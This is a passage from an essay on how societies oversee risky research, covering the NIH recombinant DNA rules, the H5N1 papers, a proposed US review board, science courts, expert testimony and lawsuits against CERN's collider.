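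Critics also object that the participants had a stake in the outcome. Nearly everyone who could vote on the rules wanted to get back to work, and some stood to make money. Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors of gene cloning, signed the 1974 letter and co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The scientists' best reply is that they publicized a danger nobody had demonstrated and stopped their own experiments, when keeping quiet would have served their interests better. I find no good answer to that from anyone who thinks the whole exercise was cynical.

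Self-interest matters more in the later decision about when to relax the precautions, because the people who made that decision would benefit directly from relaxing them. People living near the laboratories were not represented at Asilomar, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon set up a citizens' board to examine the risks for itself.

### From a conference to a committee in every institution

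NIH turned the scientists' agreement into rules. Its new advisory committee drafted the NIH Guidelines, which the agency issued in June 1976 and relaxed in stages over the following years. Institutions had to follow them to receive NIH funding. Green asks in a footnote whether this counts as regulation or only as a condition of funding. The difference may be small for a university that depends on federal grants.

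The institutional biosafety committee does most of the day-to-day oversight. The scientist leading a project assesses its risks, proposes a level of containment and submits the plan. The committee makes its own assessment and reviews the facilities, procedures and staff training. It can approve the project, ask for stricter precautions or refuse. It reviews approved work periodically and examines accidents. Laboratories that handle the more dangerous microbes also need a biological safety officer, who inspects them and reports problems to the committee.

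This procedure makes good use of local knowledge, since committee members may know that a ventilation system is unreliable or that a group is short of experienced staff. They also work near the laboratories and would be among the first people at risk from a leak. But they are reviewing their own institution. At Kawaoka's university, the committee typically has 18 voting members and includes two members of the public, according to UW–Madison's *UW 6102*, so the outsiders can ask awkward questions but are too few to outvote the other members.

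### What the 2026 draft would change

NIH's August 2026 draft policy would keep these committees and their minimum of two outside members, but would change what they oversee and how much the public can see.

| Subject | Current Guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material | Also natural human pathogens, toxins and prions, but no longer modified plants |
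| Institution's commitment | Registers its committee and updates NIH every year | Gives a written assurance, which NIH must approve, for up to four years |
| Serious incidents | Report within 30 days, or immediately for certain exposures | Notice within 24 hours and a full report within 30 days |
| Access to incident reports | On request, under freedom of information law | On the institution's website for at least five years |

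Half a century after the choices of 1974, the Guidelines still apply to the technique that worried Berg and his colleagues. So they cover some harmless modified plants but not an unmodified deadly virus, although other federal rules cover many such viruses.

The draft deals with conflicts of interest mainly through publicity. Committee members could not help approve projects in which they take part or have a financial or other conflict, but they could still answer the committee's questions and count toward the quorum. Committees have had to post their meeting minutes since June 2025, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page. Under the draft they would also post incident reports, including those too minor to send to NIH. Outsiders could then notice if a committee never refuses anything, but they would still depend on what its members chose to write down.

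Publicity may also discourage people from admitting mistakes, so the draft provides for a national data center where institutions could confidentially report near misses. NIH could not use these reports for enforcement or funding decisions unless the incident had caused an infection or a release into the environment. Campus safety professionals had favored a similar measure, anonymous reporting, at a meeting recorded in NIH's *CSHEMA Summary* (2026). They also warned that smaller institutions would struggle to oversee a wider range of research.

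Other groups disagreed about how far to trust local judgment. NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026), which covers a discussion with microbiologists, includes a suggestion to give institutions' own biosafety officers more power instead of requiring NIH approval for certain experiments. According to NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026), representatives of Biosafety Now, which campaigns for tighter control of pathogen research, wanted rules that apply to everyone, have a basis in law and involve the public. The draft gives them more openness, but it remains a funding condition. It would cover privately funded projects at any institution that receives NIH money, but not elsewhere.

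The comment period has closed, but NIH does not appear to have issued a final policy as of early December 2026. Under the draft, the policy would take effect six months after final publication, so the current Guidelines will probably stay in force until at least mid-2027.

### The H5N1 papers

The dispute over the two bird flu studies in 2011 and 2012 tested whether self-governance could handle the risk of misuse, which the Asilomar organizers had left aside. In November 2011 the US advisory board recommended omitting the methods. According to Rozell, this was the first time the board had asked for restrictions on a publication since its creation in 2005. In December the Dutch government told Fouchier to apply for an export license before publishing, under a European regulation meant to stop the spread of weapons. It granted the license within days, but many scientists were shocked that the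 regulation could apply to virology.

In January 2012 the leading influenza laboratories agreed to pause such experiments until new guidelines were in place. The World Health Organization's panel met in February and backed full publication. Fouchier and Kawaoka took part, as did representatives of research funders and journals. In March the American board looked at revised versions of the papers and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared later that year.

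The board's majority had a better explanation for the reversal than the critics' charge of yielding to pressure implies. The revised papers explained the danger more clearly, and the board had heard more about the benefits for public health. Supporters of publication argued that health agencies needed the details to recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that nobody had a workable way to share the methods only with people who had a legitimate use for them. Six members who saw the same evidence were still not persuaded about Fouchier's paper. Rozell refers readers to a book co-written by Michael Osterholm, who served on the board, for an insider's view of the pressure on it.

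The influenza scientists kept to their pause, as scientists had in 1974. But Berg's committee had called for its pause before the experiments that worried it most were done, whereas the influenza laboratories paused only after doing theirs. The disagreement between the advisory bodies also weakens Goldberg's argument that outsiders can rely on a scientific consensus. Expertise in influenza was not enough to judge whether a terrorist could use the papers, because that also required knowledge of terrorists.

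On the day of the board's reversal, NIH released a four-page policy on research with both clear benefits and obvious malicious uses. The policy guided institutional biosafety committees, which NIH had created to prevent accidents, so they took on part of the job of considering misuse. The 2026 draft would require high containment and a health plan for staff who work with H5N1 strains that spread among mammals. The separate federal policy of July 2026 now governs whether anyone may do the most dangerous experiments.

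Many virologists think critics underestimate how much outside control virologists already accept. On October 20, 2026, the virologist Angela Rasmussen published *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, a satirical reply to people who say her profession cannot regulate itself. She points out that institutions, local and federal authorities, and sometimes international bodies all regulate virology. "We do not and are not allowed to take catastrophic risks," she writes. She vouches for virologists' own judgment when she says "do not" and credits their regulators when she says "are not allowed to," though the rules in 2011 allowed the H5N1 experiments.

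## Put independent experts into the deciding body

In 2011 no federal body outside NIH had both the knowledge to judge the H5N1 experiments and the power to refuse them money. The biosecurity advisory board had expert members, but it could only give advice, and it saw the work once the papers were ready to publish. Some reformers want to close this gap by giving the regulator experts of its own. They doubt that lawyers will ever learn enough science, and they don't want a regulator to borrow its judgment from the people who hope to run the experiment. (Some governments have acted on the same idea by founding public institutes to test AI models.)

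The designs differ mainly in how much of the decision they give to experts. A review board would decide whether the research goes ahead, while a science court would rule only on disputed facts. In Sweden's land and environment courts, engineers and scientists vote alongside the judge. A recent American proposal would have specialists review the evidence but leave the decision to the judge.

### A board with a veto

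The most developed American plan for a board is the *Risky Research Review Act*, a bill that Senators Rand Paul and Gary Peters introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2025. It would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board, an independent agency with final authority over federal funding for high-risk research. That category covers experiments that may make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease, as well as work on such pathogens that others could readily misuse.

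Supporters want to take the final decision away from NIH, which pays for much of the research it reviews. Redfield and Moffit (2026) argue in *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* that an independent commission should make it instead. In a statement from the Office of Senator Rand Paul, Representative Morgan Griffith, who introduced the House version of the bill, said NIH had proved incapable of reviewing risky applications properly. He cited the EcoHealth Alliance, which received NIH money for coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

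The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) describes a disputed experiment in which researchers inserted spike proteins from eight coronaviruses into a bat coronavirus, and the modified virus could infect human cells. NIH was judging the danger of its own project when it reportedly concluded that the work fell outside both the government's 2014 funding pause and the review rules that followed. Critics think the pause should have covered it. Defenders reply that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not made it more transmissible.

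Under the bill, applicants for federal money would declare, under penalty of perjury, whether their project was high-risk. The funding agency would check the declaration and send high-risk proposals to the board, which would have 120 days to decide by majority vote. Members would weigh eleven factors, including whether a safer method could produce the same benefits, and no single factor would be decisive. They would also set minimum requirements for containment, security and staff vetting. An agency that disagreed with the decision could ask for a meeting but could not overrule the board.

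The President would appoint nine US citizens to the board, after considering names from the leaders of two congressional committees. Five would be life scientists, two national security experts and one a biosafety expert, all from outside government. The ninth, the executive director, would chair the board and must also be a distinguished life scientist. With six of the nine votes, life scientists would still control the board, but they would not be the ones applying for funding.

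The conflict-of-interest rules vary by position. Ordinary members could keep outside jobs on terms set by the federal Office of Government Ethics. They would have to disclose any high-risk research they had done, which the bill treats as a potential conflict, and the board could exclude or remove them if the ethics office found an actual conflict. The director could not have taken part in federally funded high-risk research in the previous three years. The staff, up to 25 people, could not take part in any federally funded research while working for the board. Because federal agencies fund so much academic biology, most staff would have to stop doing laboratory research, and their knowledge would gradually become outdated. Ordinary members would have more current knowledge but closer ties to the field.

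Under the U.S. Government policy of July 2026, funding agencies were to set up a review body by mid-October. Its role is narrower than that of the proposed board.

| | Board proposed in the bill | Review body under the 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Executive branch policy |
| Members | Nine people from outside government | Officials and subject experts, with no fixed number |
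| Clearly dangerous research | Board may approve it if the benefits justify the risk | No federal funding |
| Time for an ordinary review | 120 days | 90 days where practicable |
| Force of its conclusion | Binds the funding agency | Recommendation to the funding agency |

If the board can only make recommendations, the agency considering funding the research still has the final say. Making the board's decisions binding fixes this, but it also makes any fault in the board more serious. In *A Risky Review of Research*, Koblentz, Gillum and Moritz (2024) found several such faults in an earlier version of the bill. These specialists in biodefense and biosafety accept that reviewing such work takes a mix of disciplines, but they object that the board could call in any federally funded life science proposal, however harmless, in a field that received $42.5 billion from federal agencies in 2020.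 Anxious agencies might label too much research high-risk, and a review could delay a grant by five months. Some scientists might then turn to private or foreign funders who ask fewer questions.

Koblentz and colleagues also worry about political pressure on the board, and the 2025 bill keeps most of the provisions that troubled them. Congressional committees would have access to all the board's records and receive a briefing at least every quarter, and any member of Congress could demand information within 30 days. The board would be independent of NIH but heavily exposed to politicians. Board members have a reason to vote against research if they expect a hearing when it leads to an accident but not when rejecting it prevents a vaccine from being developed.

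The bill has stalled. The Senate Homeland Security Committee approved it by 11 votes to 2 on July 30, 2025, according to Herrin's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*, and it joined the list of bills awaiting the full Senate that September. As of June 2026, Congress Docket's tracking page, *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), showed no further action. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again, as they did after the committee approved the 2024 version by 8 votes to 1.

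### Kantrowitz's science court

The proposed board would settle scientific and moral questions in a single vote. It would have to judge both the scientific question of whether a modified virus would spread among people and the moral question of whether the public should bear that risk for a better vaccine. Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist, thought one body should not answer both kinds of question.

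Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, traces the idea to a 1967 article by Kantrowitz. Kantrowitz was concerned with what he called mixed decisions, which combine new science with political or moral choices and cannot wait for scientists to agree. Governments usually took these decisions to advisory committees, which he distrusted because their members had often already made up their minds and did not have to answer to the public. He proposed separating the facts from the values, and having some scientists argue a case and others judge it.

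In 1976, a presidential task force worked out a procedure for settling factual disputes between experts. Experts on each side would list the factual claims their case depended on. Claims the other side accepted would stand, and the two sides would argue about the rest and cross-examine each other before a panel of scientists from neighboring fields, who could follow the argument but had no stake in it. The panel would publish its findings of fact but make no policy recommendations. In the H5N1 dispute, such a panel might have ruled on how likely the new mutations were to let the virus spread among people, and left officials to decide whether to fund or publish the work.

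Critics attacked the plan at a public meeting in September 1976 and afterwards. One called it "profoundly naïve, internally inconsistent, and inherently unworkable," and others compared it to Orwell's *1984* because an official tribunal would declare what was scientifically true. The White House had backed the idea, but according to Jurs, political support fell sharply after the presidential election that November. Supporters hoped to test the procedure on a dispute about a high-voltage power line in western Minnesota, but never did. By 1980 the proposal was no longer under serious consideration.

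Politics explains the timing, but the Minnesota dispute also points to a weakness in the court's design. Many of the farmers who opposed the line objected to its route across their land and doubted that anybody needed it. A ruling on the line's health effects would not have addressed those objections. Somebody also has to choose which factual questions the court will hear, and that choice can favor one side before the hearing starts.

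Judges also need to know how much evidence is enough to call something a fact, and that should depend partly on how harmful a mistake would be. A scientist might reasonably accept a weak argument that a new microscope is safe but reject an equally weak argument that a new virus is safe. Kantrowitz's separation is still useful, because a panel can report its evidence and doubts without deciding how much risk is acceptable. But the panel would have to report how confident it is in each finding instead of simply ruling it true or false.

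Cross-examination can reveal what an applicant has withheld, because an opposing expert knows what to ask. But if nobody knows whether a mutation would have the same effect in people, the panel can only say so, and the officials still have to decide.

### What *Loper Bright* changed

Opponents of an expert body's decision can often challenge it before a judge with no scientific training. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, American federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law that it administered. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves what such laws mean.

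Critics see this as a move away from expertise because many ambiguities in technical laws are partly scientific. Justice Elena Kagan's dissent cited a law that covers any "protein." The agency had to decide which chains of amino acids count as proteins, and she thought a court was poorly equipped to do that. In an air pollution case one day earlier, the majority opinion had repeatedly referred to nitrous oxide, which is laughing gas, when it meant nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. The legal scholar Faigman (2025) writes in *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy* that agencies' greater expertise is enough to make the shift seem unwise, though he largely avoids judging whether it was legally right.

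The ruling has a serious defence. A 1946 statute tells courts to decide questions of law when they review agency actions, and the majority reasoned that judges are better than agencies at interpreting statutes. Courts must still defer to an agency's findings of fact, and they can give weight to its reading of a law where that reading draws on its expertise. Congress can also let an agency define a term. Defenders of the ruling add that an agency is not independent when it interprets the limits of its own power, and that under the old doctrine its interpretation could change with each new president.

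This is persuasive for ordinary legal words, but law and science are harder to separate in risky research. The dispute over the Wuhan experiment was partly about whether giving a virus new proteins counts as enhancing it if the virus could already infect human cells. Answering that requires knowledge of both virology and what Congress meant. The proposed Risky Research Review Act would give the board "final and ultimate authority" to interpret the definitions of dangerous research in disputes with agencies and applicants, apparently to address this problem. *Loper Bright* leaves room for such a clause, but courts would still have to decide how far it reaches.

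### Judges with technical training

If judges are to decide such questions, one remedy is to put scientists among them. In Sweden, a regional land and environment court normally hears a major case with four voting members, who are a legally trained presiding judge, a technical judge with a background in engineering or natural science, and two part-time members with relevant practical experience. These courts handle matters such as pollution, water projects and land use. Appeals go to a higher court that also includes technical judges.

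A technical judge can ask a witness difficult follow-up questions and can correct misunderstandings during the court's deliberations, when a court-appointed witness is usually no longer present. But if a technical judge explains a point of toxicology wrongly in private, neither party can cross-examine anyone about it. A court can reduce this risk by putting important technical assumptions to the parties before it rules.

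Jurs wants the United States to create a federal Court of Scientific Jurisdiction for its most complex science and technology cases. He thinks it would bring expertise into the judiciary and make results more accurate and consistent. He quotes the law professor Harold Korn, who complained in 1966 that the judicial system had an "extreme tolerance for low-accuracy results." His precedents include the bankruptcy courts, state business courts and the patent appeals court, though the patent appeals court had not convinced Posner.

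A specialized court needs a steady supply of similar cases. Environmental permits provide one, but lawsuits over potentially catastrophic experiments are rare. A general science court could get enough cases by also hearing disputes over patents, drugs and chemicals, but its judges would come to a virology case with good general scientific judgment and little knowledge of viruses. They would probably learn about viruses more easily than a lawyer would, but they would still depend on witnesses for most of what makes the case difficult.

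### Referees for expert witnesses

Faigman would keep ordinary judges and give them better advice. He accepts that judges are often the right people to decide scientific questions in court, but he considers most of them unqualified and has little hope of training them. He notes that fewer than 5,000 people with STEM degrees applied to American law schools in 2023, or 6.6 percent of all applicants.

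Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision in 1993, judges may admit an expert's testimony only if the science behind it is valid. The Court suggested a list of factors to consider, including error rates and whether the method had been peer reviewed. Faigman says lower courts soon began reciting this list without really applying it. Courts can also appoint neutral experts, but many judges are reluctant to because they are used to letting each side present its own case.

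He proposes peer review, the process journals use to have specialists assess a paper before publication. The parties would still hire their own experts. Independent specialists would then review those experts' reports for the court, and the judge would consider the reviews when deciding the case. The reviewers would have no vote and, unlike Kantrowitz's panel, would not issue findings.

Peer review should work best on general scientific questions. Faigman points out that glyphosate, a weedkiller, carries the same cancer risk in Brooklyn as in Manhattan, whereas deciding whether it caused one person's cancer requires a further and much harder inference. Similarly, with risky research, reviewers could assess an estimate of how often high-containment laboratories leak. They would find it harder to say how far that average applies to a particular laboratory with a new building and an inexperienced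 team.

Faigman tried to put the idea into practice by founding a company, JuriLytics, with Amit Lakhani. It sold academic reviews of expert reports to lawyers and judges. In one Mississippi case, the trial court appointed JuriLytics as a technical adviser, and it supplied two independent reviews of each side's reports on auditing standards and two more on causation and damages. The state's supreme court mentioned the company's role in a 2017 decision. JuriLytics closed in 2020, during the pandemic.

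Some lawyers liked the service, but many preferred feedback that supported their side to a frank account of the science. Their preference is understandable, since a review that finds the client's expert wrong gives the lawyer a new problem. Several judges told Faigman that they did not want to hire a for-profit company but would probably welcome the same service from a non-profit organization. The experience suggests that the court, not the parties, should commission the reviews, and that a public or charitable body should provide them. One company's sales cannot show whether the reviews lead to better rulings.

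Speed would be another difficulty in a case about a dangerous experiment. Academic peer review often takes months, while a judge considering a preliminary injunction may have days or weeks. A standing list of reviewers could help if its organizers had checked the reviewers for conflicts of interest in advance.

### When everyone competent knows the applicant

All these designs need people who are both competent and independent, and a small field may have none. Thirty-nine researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, signed the letter announcing the influenza pause of 2012. Anyone else with hands-on experience of such experiments had probably published with the applicants, competed with them, or depended for grants on the same funder or on the applicants' good opinion.

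Even the direction of a rival's bias is hard to predict. A rival who wants to publish first gains if the experiment is refused, but one who plans a similar experiment next year gains if its approval sets a precedent. Both may believe they are judging the science.

Koblentz and colleagues argued that the bill's conflict rules could exclude scientists who had done high-risk research and leave the board without the knowledge it needed. The 2025 text does not bar these scientists from ordinary membership, but the ethics office could find a conflict and the board could exclude them from a case. Suppose one of the board's scientists has worked with modified flu viruses and a proposal involves such a virus. Without that member, the other eight know less about the most important question, but if the member stays, they may defer on every technical point and let one person with ties to the field in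 effect decide the case.

Kantrowitz proposed recruiting judges from adjacent fields. A bacteriologist can understand a virologist's methods without competing for the same grants, and may notice an assumption that virologists take for granted. Kent, for example, criticized the Brookhaven risk limits from outside the team. Two of the most persistent critics of experiments like Fouchier's, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the molecular biologist Richard Ebright, did not make enhanced flu viruses themselves.

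But an outsider from a neighboring field may not know which step in a procedure tends to go wrong. The biochemists who took up recombinant DNA in the 1970s had this problem. Scientists from neighboring fields may also share the wish to keep regulators out of science, because the next restriction could affect them.

Foreign experts are less likely to depend on the applicant's employer or national funder. Appointing them adds the least independence in fields where researchers compete internationally, as the almost simultaneous results from Rotterdam and Wisconsin showed. Fouchier, who led the Rotterdam group, would have counted as a foreign expert in a review of an American project. Governments are also reluctant to show foreigners classified assessments of how an enemy might misuse the research. The Senate bill reserves board seats and staff jobs for citizens, but not places on the outside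 panels that could advise the board.

Retired scientists no longer need grants or promotion, and they remember how laboratories work when no inspector is present. They are still not fully independent, since their former students may be among the applicants and their reputations may rest on the kind of research under review. Their knowledge also goes out of date. A virologist who retired ten years ago may judge a containment plan well but badly underestimate what a small laboratory can now do with synthetic DNA. The bill's three-year rule for the director is a milder version of the same compromise between independence and current knowledge.

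A regulator can avoid some of these losses by letting insiders speak but not vote. NIH's draft policy does this for biosafety committee members who have a conflict. A board could go further by hearing one insider who supports the experiment and one who opposes it, then leaving the decision to scientists from nearby fields. This is close to Kantrowitz's procedure, and it works only if an insider will argue against a colleague in public. In a field of a few dozen people, doing so could hurt their career, particularly if they are young and will need references and grants.

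Independent experts are scarcer for some dangers than for others. Biosafety is a separate profession, so a regulator can find people who know how pathogens escape from laboratories without asking the applicant's rivals. National security experts can judge who might misuse a published method. The regulator most needs the small circle of specialists when the danger depends on what a new organism will do, as it did with H5N1. A board with only one biosafety seat would make little use of the expertise that is easiest to find outside that circle.

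## Let non-experts judge the procedure instead of the science

A small field may have no independent experts to serve on a review board or as judges. A regulator can still examine how the available experts reached their conclusion, including which criticisms they answered and how often they had to change their argument. This takes time and sometimes legal power, but very little knowledge of physics or virology. A lawyer or an ordinary citizen might therefore be able to oversee research without being trained to do it.

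This approach works only if someone who can't follow a scientific argument can have good reasons to trust one scientist more than another. Philosophers call the question of whether this is possible the novice/expert problem.

### How a novice can choose between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman thinks that a novice can sometimes judge which of two disagreeing experts to trust, and *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) describes five kinds of evidence that help.

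A novice can judge two experts partly by watching them argue. The novice usually can't check their premises, but can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, which is some evidence that the first knows more. Quick, smooth answers are weaker evidence, because a well-coached witness can give them too.

A novice can also count how many other experts agree with each side, but the count may mean very little. Suppose an expert accepts 80 percent of the true claims in a field and 20 percent of the false ones. The expert's acceptance of a claim is then four times as likely if the claim is true, so it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4. If a second expert, Y, agrees with the first, X, the odds should rise by a further factor of

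P(Y agrees, given that X accepts the claim and it is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X accepts the claim and it is false)

If Y is just as accurate and works independently, this ratio is 4 again, and the two experts together multiply the odds by 16. If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1 and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if Y copies X only half the time, provided Y is no less likely to do so when X is wrong. So a thousand people who believe whatever a guru says add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. A second expert's agreement is useful only if that expert might have caught the first one's mistake.

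Goldman's third kind of evidence is what other experts think of the two rivals, including the degrees and posts those experts have given them. This evidence has the same weakness, since people who share a mistaken belief may award each other credentials.

The fourth is evidence of bias. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the reports funded by non-profit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. A reader can see why that matters without knowing any pharmacology. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder for a novice to detect, because the experts they would ask share it too.

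Goldman thinks the best evidence may be an expert's track record. Only an astronomer can say today whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't. But track records help least with catastrophic risks. A laboratory's safety officer can build one by forecasting minor accidents, but if a physicist wrongly predicts that an experiment won't destroy the Earth, nobody will survive to record the error.

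The legal scholar Scott Brewer had already argued, in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998), that judges cannot choose between scientists in a defensible way. He imagines mathematicians who disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and a panel of twelve non-mathematicians who hear both sides and decide. Few people would trust the panel's answer, yet courts settle scientific disputes in a similar way. Brewer thinks a judge must understand the aims and methods of science to have a good reason for believing one scientist over another. Most judges don't, so they rely on credentials, reputation and demeanor, and their choice is "epistemically arbitrary" even when it is right. He thinks this also violates a legal principle he calls intellectual due process, which entitles people to a decision that rests on real reasons.

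The objection is strong where a judge relies on demeanor. Goldman agrees, and notes Brewer's point that lawyers will pay well for a witness who seems trustworthy. The objection is weaker where the judge relies on evidence of bias or a track record, which can give real reasons to trust one expert over another without understanding the science. But even a judge who knows which expert to trust more may not know how large the risk is. A recent philosophy paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that novices have little hope of settling the scientific question themselves, but is also pessimistic about the alternatives.

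A regulator has one advantage over Brewer's panel, which had to say whether the proof was correct. A regulator can say that the people vouching for an experiment haven't yet given outsiders enough reason to rely on them, without deciding whether those people are right.

### The collider lawsuits

Johnson built a legal method on roughly this idea, using the Large Hadron Collider as his example. The collider, a 27-kilometer ring under the French-Swiss border, belongs to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Some critics feared that its collisions would produce microscopic black holes that would grow until they swallowed the Earth. Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes four attempts to stop the collider in court.

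| Court | Who sued | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| District court in Zurich | A plaintiff named Schröter, against CERN | Protection from a danger to the plaintiff's life | Dismissed, because a treaty gives CERN immunity in Switzerland |
| German courts | Schröter, against Germany | Make Germany use its CERN membership to prevent operation at full power | Failed, and the Constitutional Court declined to take the case in 2010 |
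| European Court of Human Rights | Markus Goritschnig, against Austria | An emergency order to halt the start | Refused in a short email that gave no reasons |
| Federal court in Hawaii | Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, against the US Department of Energy | An environmental study before the machine started | Dismissed for lack of jurisdiction in 2008 |

Wagner and Sancho had no lawyer, and Sancho described himself as a leading researcher in "Time Theory." Judge Helen Gillmor still took them seriously. She wrote that the scientific debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists," but she found the American share in the project too small to bring it under US environmental law. She suggested that the argument belonged in politics. Even if they had won, the government would only have had to write a report. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, reasoning that the lack of an American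 report would not cause the Earth's destruction.

The German Constitutional Court came closest to discussing the physics. It said that a plaintiff must coherently explain how the damage could happen, and that general distrust of the laws of physics isn't enough.

Johnson thinks a better-planned suit could go further. CERN's treaties don't protect it in the United States, and a laboratory in Illinois processes so much of CERN's data that a court there could probably hear a case against CERN. American courts rarely forbid something merely because it is dangerous, but they can. During the Second World War, a railroad sued a coal company whose mining might have sent a landslide onto the track. The trial judge thought a slide was too unlikely to hit a passing train, but in 1946 the appeals court reversed the decision, saying that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever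 odds."

### Why the usual legal tests fail

If a judge ever reached the merits, Johnson argues, the three legal tests that normally help with such a case would all break down.

Under one version of the test for a preliminary injunction, the plaintiff must raise serious questions and show that the balance of hardship tips sharply in the plaintiff's favor. The hardship requirement is easily met, because the loss of the planet far outweighs thousands of idle workers and years of delayed discoveries. The outcome therefore depends on whether the questions are serious, and the hearing may come only ten days after the defendant learns of the case. Johnson had far longer to study the physics, and by the end he could follow much of the argument but could not say who was right.

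The rules on expert evidence don't help much either. One of the *Daubert* factors is whether a theory is testable, but the only test that would confirm the critics' theory is the disaster they feared. Another factor is whether other scientists generally accept the theory. Physicists overwhelmingly accepted CERN's position, but the plaintiffs' complaint was that physicists had misjudged the risk of their own experiment. Johnson goes too far in concluding that the physicists' agreement means next to nothing. By Goldman's reasoning, a physicist's agreement would count for something if that physicist had no stake in CERN and had really checked the argument, but it is hard to find out how many such physicists there were.

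Cost-benefit analysis fails in a different way. If losing the Earth counts as an infinite loss, the expected loss is infinite even when the risk is one in a trillion, and it is zero only when the risk is exactly zero. CERN's assessors' phrase "no risk of any significance" could mean either. Posner avoided this problem by giving extinction a finite price, but Johnson shows that the result is very sensitive to its inputs. He raises the yearly value of the Brookhaven research from $250 million to $350 million and lowers the price of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, which turns Posner's loss of $100 million into a gain of $1.1 billion.

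The price put on extinction could be almost anything. American injury law gives no damages for death as such, so a quick end for everybody might in theory cost nothing. If Johnson instead counts every year of human life until the Sun expands, the loss is $3.87 septillion, a 25-digit number. The risk threshold that a judge could take from Posner's arithmetic depends on this price. With Posner's price, the Brookhaven physicists had to show that the risk was below about 1 in 12 million a year. With the larger price, they would have to show that it was below about 1 in 10 quadrillion over the life of the machine, which no physicist could hope to do. So the threshold is useful only once somebody has decided what extinction costs, and expertise in physics does not settle that.

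### Judging a safety case from outside

Johnson instead proposes asking how likely the safety assessment is to be wrong. He sorts the reasons it might be wrong into four groups and applies each group to CERN.

The theory behind a safety argument may be mistaken. A judge can't check the theory, but can ask how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. Between 1999 and 2008, physicists stopped relying on two successive arguments for the safety of colliders and moved to a third, and CERN's John Ellis called the physics of tiny black holes "a fast moving subject." These changes are less worrying than they look, because most physicists still believed the second argument, which was that any black holes would evaporate. They added the third so that safety would not depend on that belief, as a careful engineer might do. A judge would therefore need to ask why the argument had changed, as well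 as how often.

Second, the work may be careless even if the theory is right. A judge can look for long chains of reasoning and for places where the whole argument depends on one result. CERN's third argument depended on observations of eight white dwarf stars, and the source cited for five of them was a single 2007 paper. The astronomers presumably didn't know that anyone would use their measurements to show that a machine was safe.

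A judge can also look for criticism that nobody has answered. Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist, raised two objections to the paper behind CERN's safety report. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who wrote the paper, replied to only one. They may have thought the other too weak to deserve a reply, but a court can make them give one, and a layperson can tell whether they have.

Johnson's third group covers honest mistakes with psychological causes. People who have spent years working on a machine don't want to believe it is dangerous, and a close-knit group may stop listening to outsiders. He points out that Ellis called the critics "nuts." In a talk at CERN, Ellis also asked who in the audience believed that the black holes would be stable, then joked that he was holding a laser. A joke is weak evidence, because a determined lawyer could find a similar one at any large laboratory with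 a deadline. A judge would learn more from internal emails and sworn testimony, which a court can demand.

The last group is ordinary bias, and Johnson's best evidence falls here. According to him, only people with ties to CERN wrote the two main papers on the black-hole question. Five CERN employees wrote the official safety report, which relied on a paper by Giddings and Mangano. Of those two, one worked at CERN and the other was about to take up a visiting post there. Johnson writes that a drug company testing its own product this way would cause a huge scandal.

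Johnson argues that physicists might accept a small chance of disaster more readily than other people would. Defenders of the collider ask why physicists would risk the lives of their own children, and Johnson replies that nobody accuses them of wanting a disaster. Physicists also have little reason to speak up about a danger. One who warns of a danger that never appears looks foolish, and one whose warning stops the experiment can never prove it was justified.

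Johnson calls the picture "unpromising for CERN," though he thinks a disaster very unlikely and takes no position on whether a judge should have stopped the machine. CERN could have fixed its worst fault cheaply by hiring outsiders. The physicist Francesco Calogero had proposed two teams for such cases, one to assess the danger objectively and another to argue as hard as possible that it was real. A judge could require such a review before an experiment starts, which would be a much smaller step than banning it.

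### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

No court has tried Johnson's method, but the city of Cambridge had done something similar more than thirty years earlier. In the summer of 1976 Harvard was planning a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, and a newspaper article about the danger alarmed residents. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. In July the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on the research, which it later extended, and asked for a review board.

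The city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose the members. In a letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) explained that he had decided against a mixture of supporters and opponents, who would spend their time trying to win over anyone neutral. He had also decided against a panel of scientists, because the dispute was among scientists and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their minds. He named nine residents instead:

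- Francis Comunale, the city's health commissioner
- Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor
- Cornelia Wheeler, a former city councillor
- John Brusch, a doctor who specialized in infectious diseases
- Constance Hughes, a public health nurse and social worker
- Sister Mary Lucille Banach, secretary to the directors of a local hospital
- William LeMessurier, a structural engineer
- Sheldon Krimsky, who helped run an environmental policy program at Tufts University
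- Mary Nicoloro, a member of a neighborhood committee

Some of the board members knew medicine, but none was a molecular biologist. The board had eight members by the time it reported, and Hayes was its chairman.

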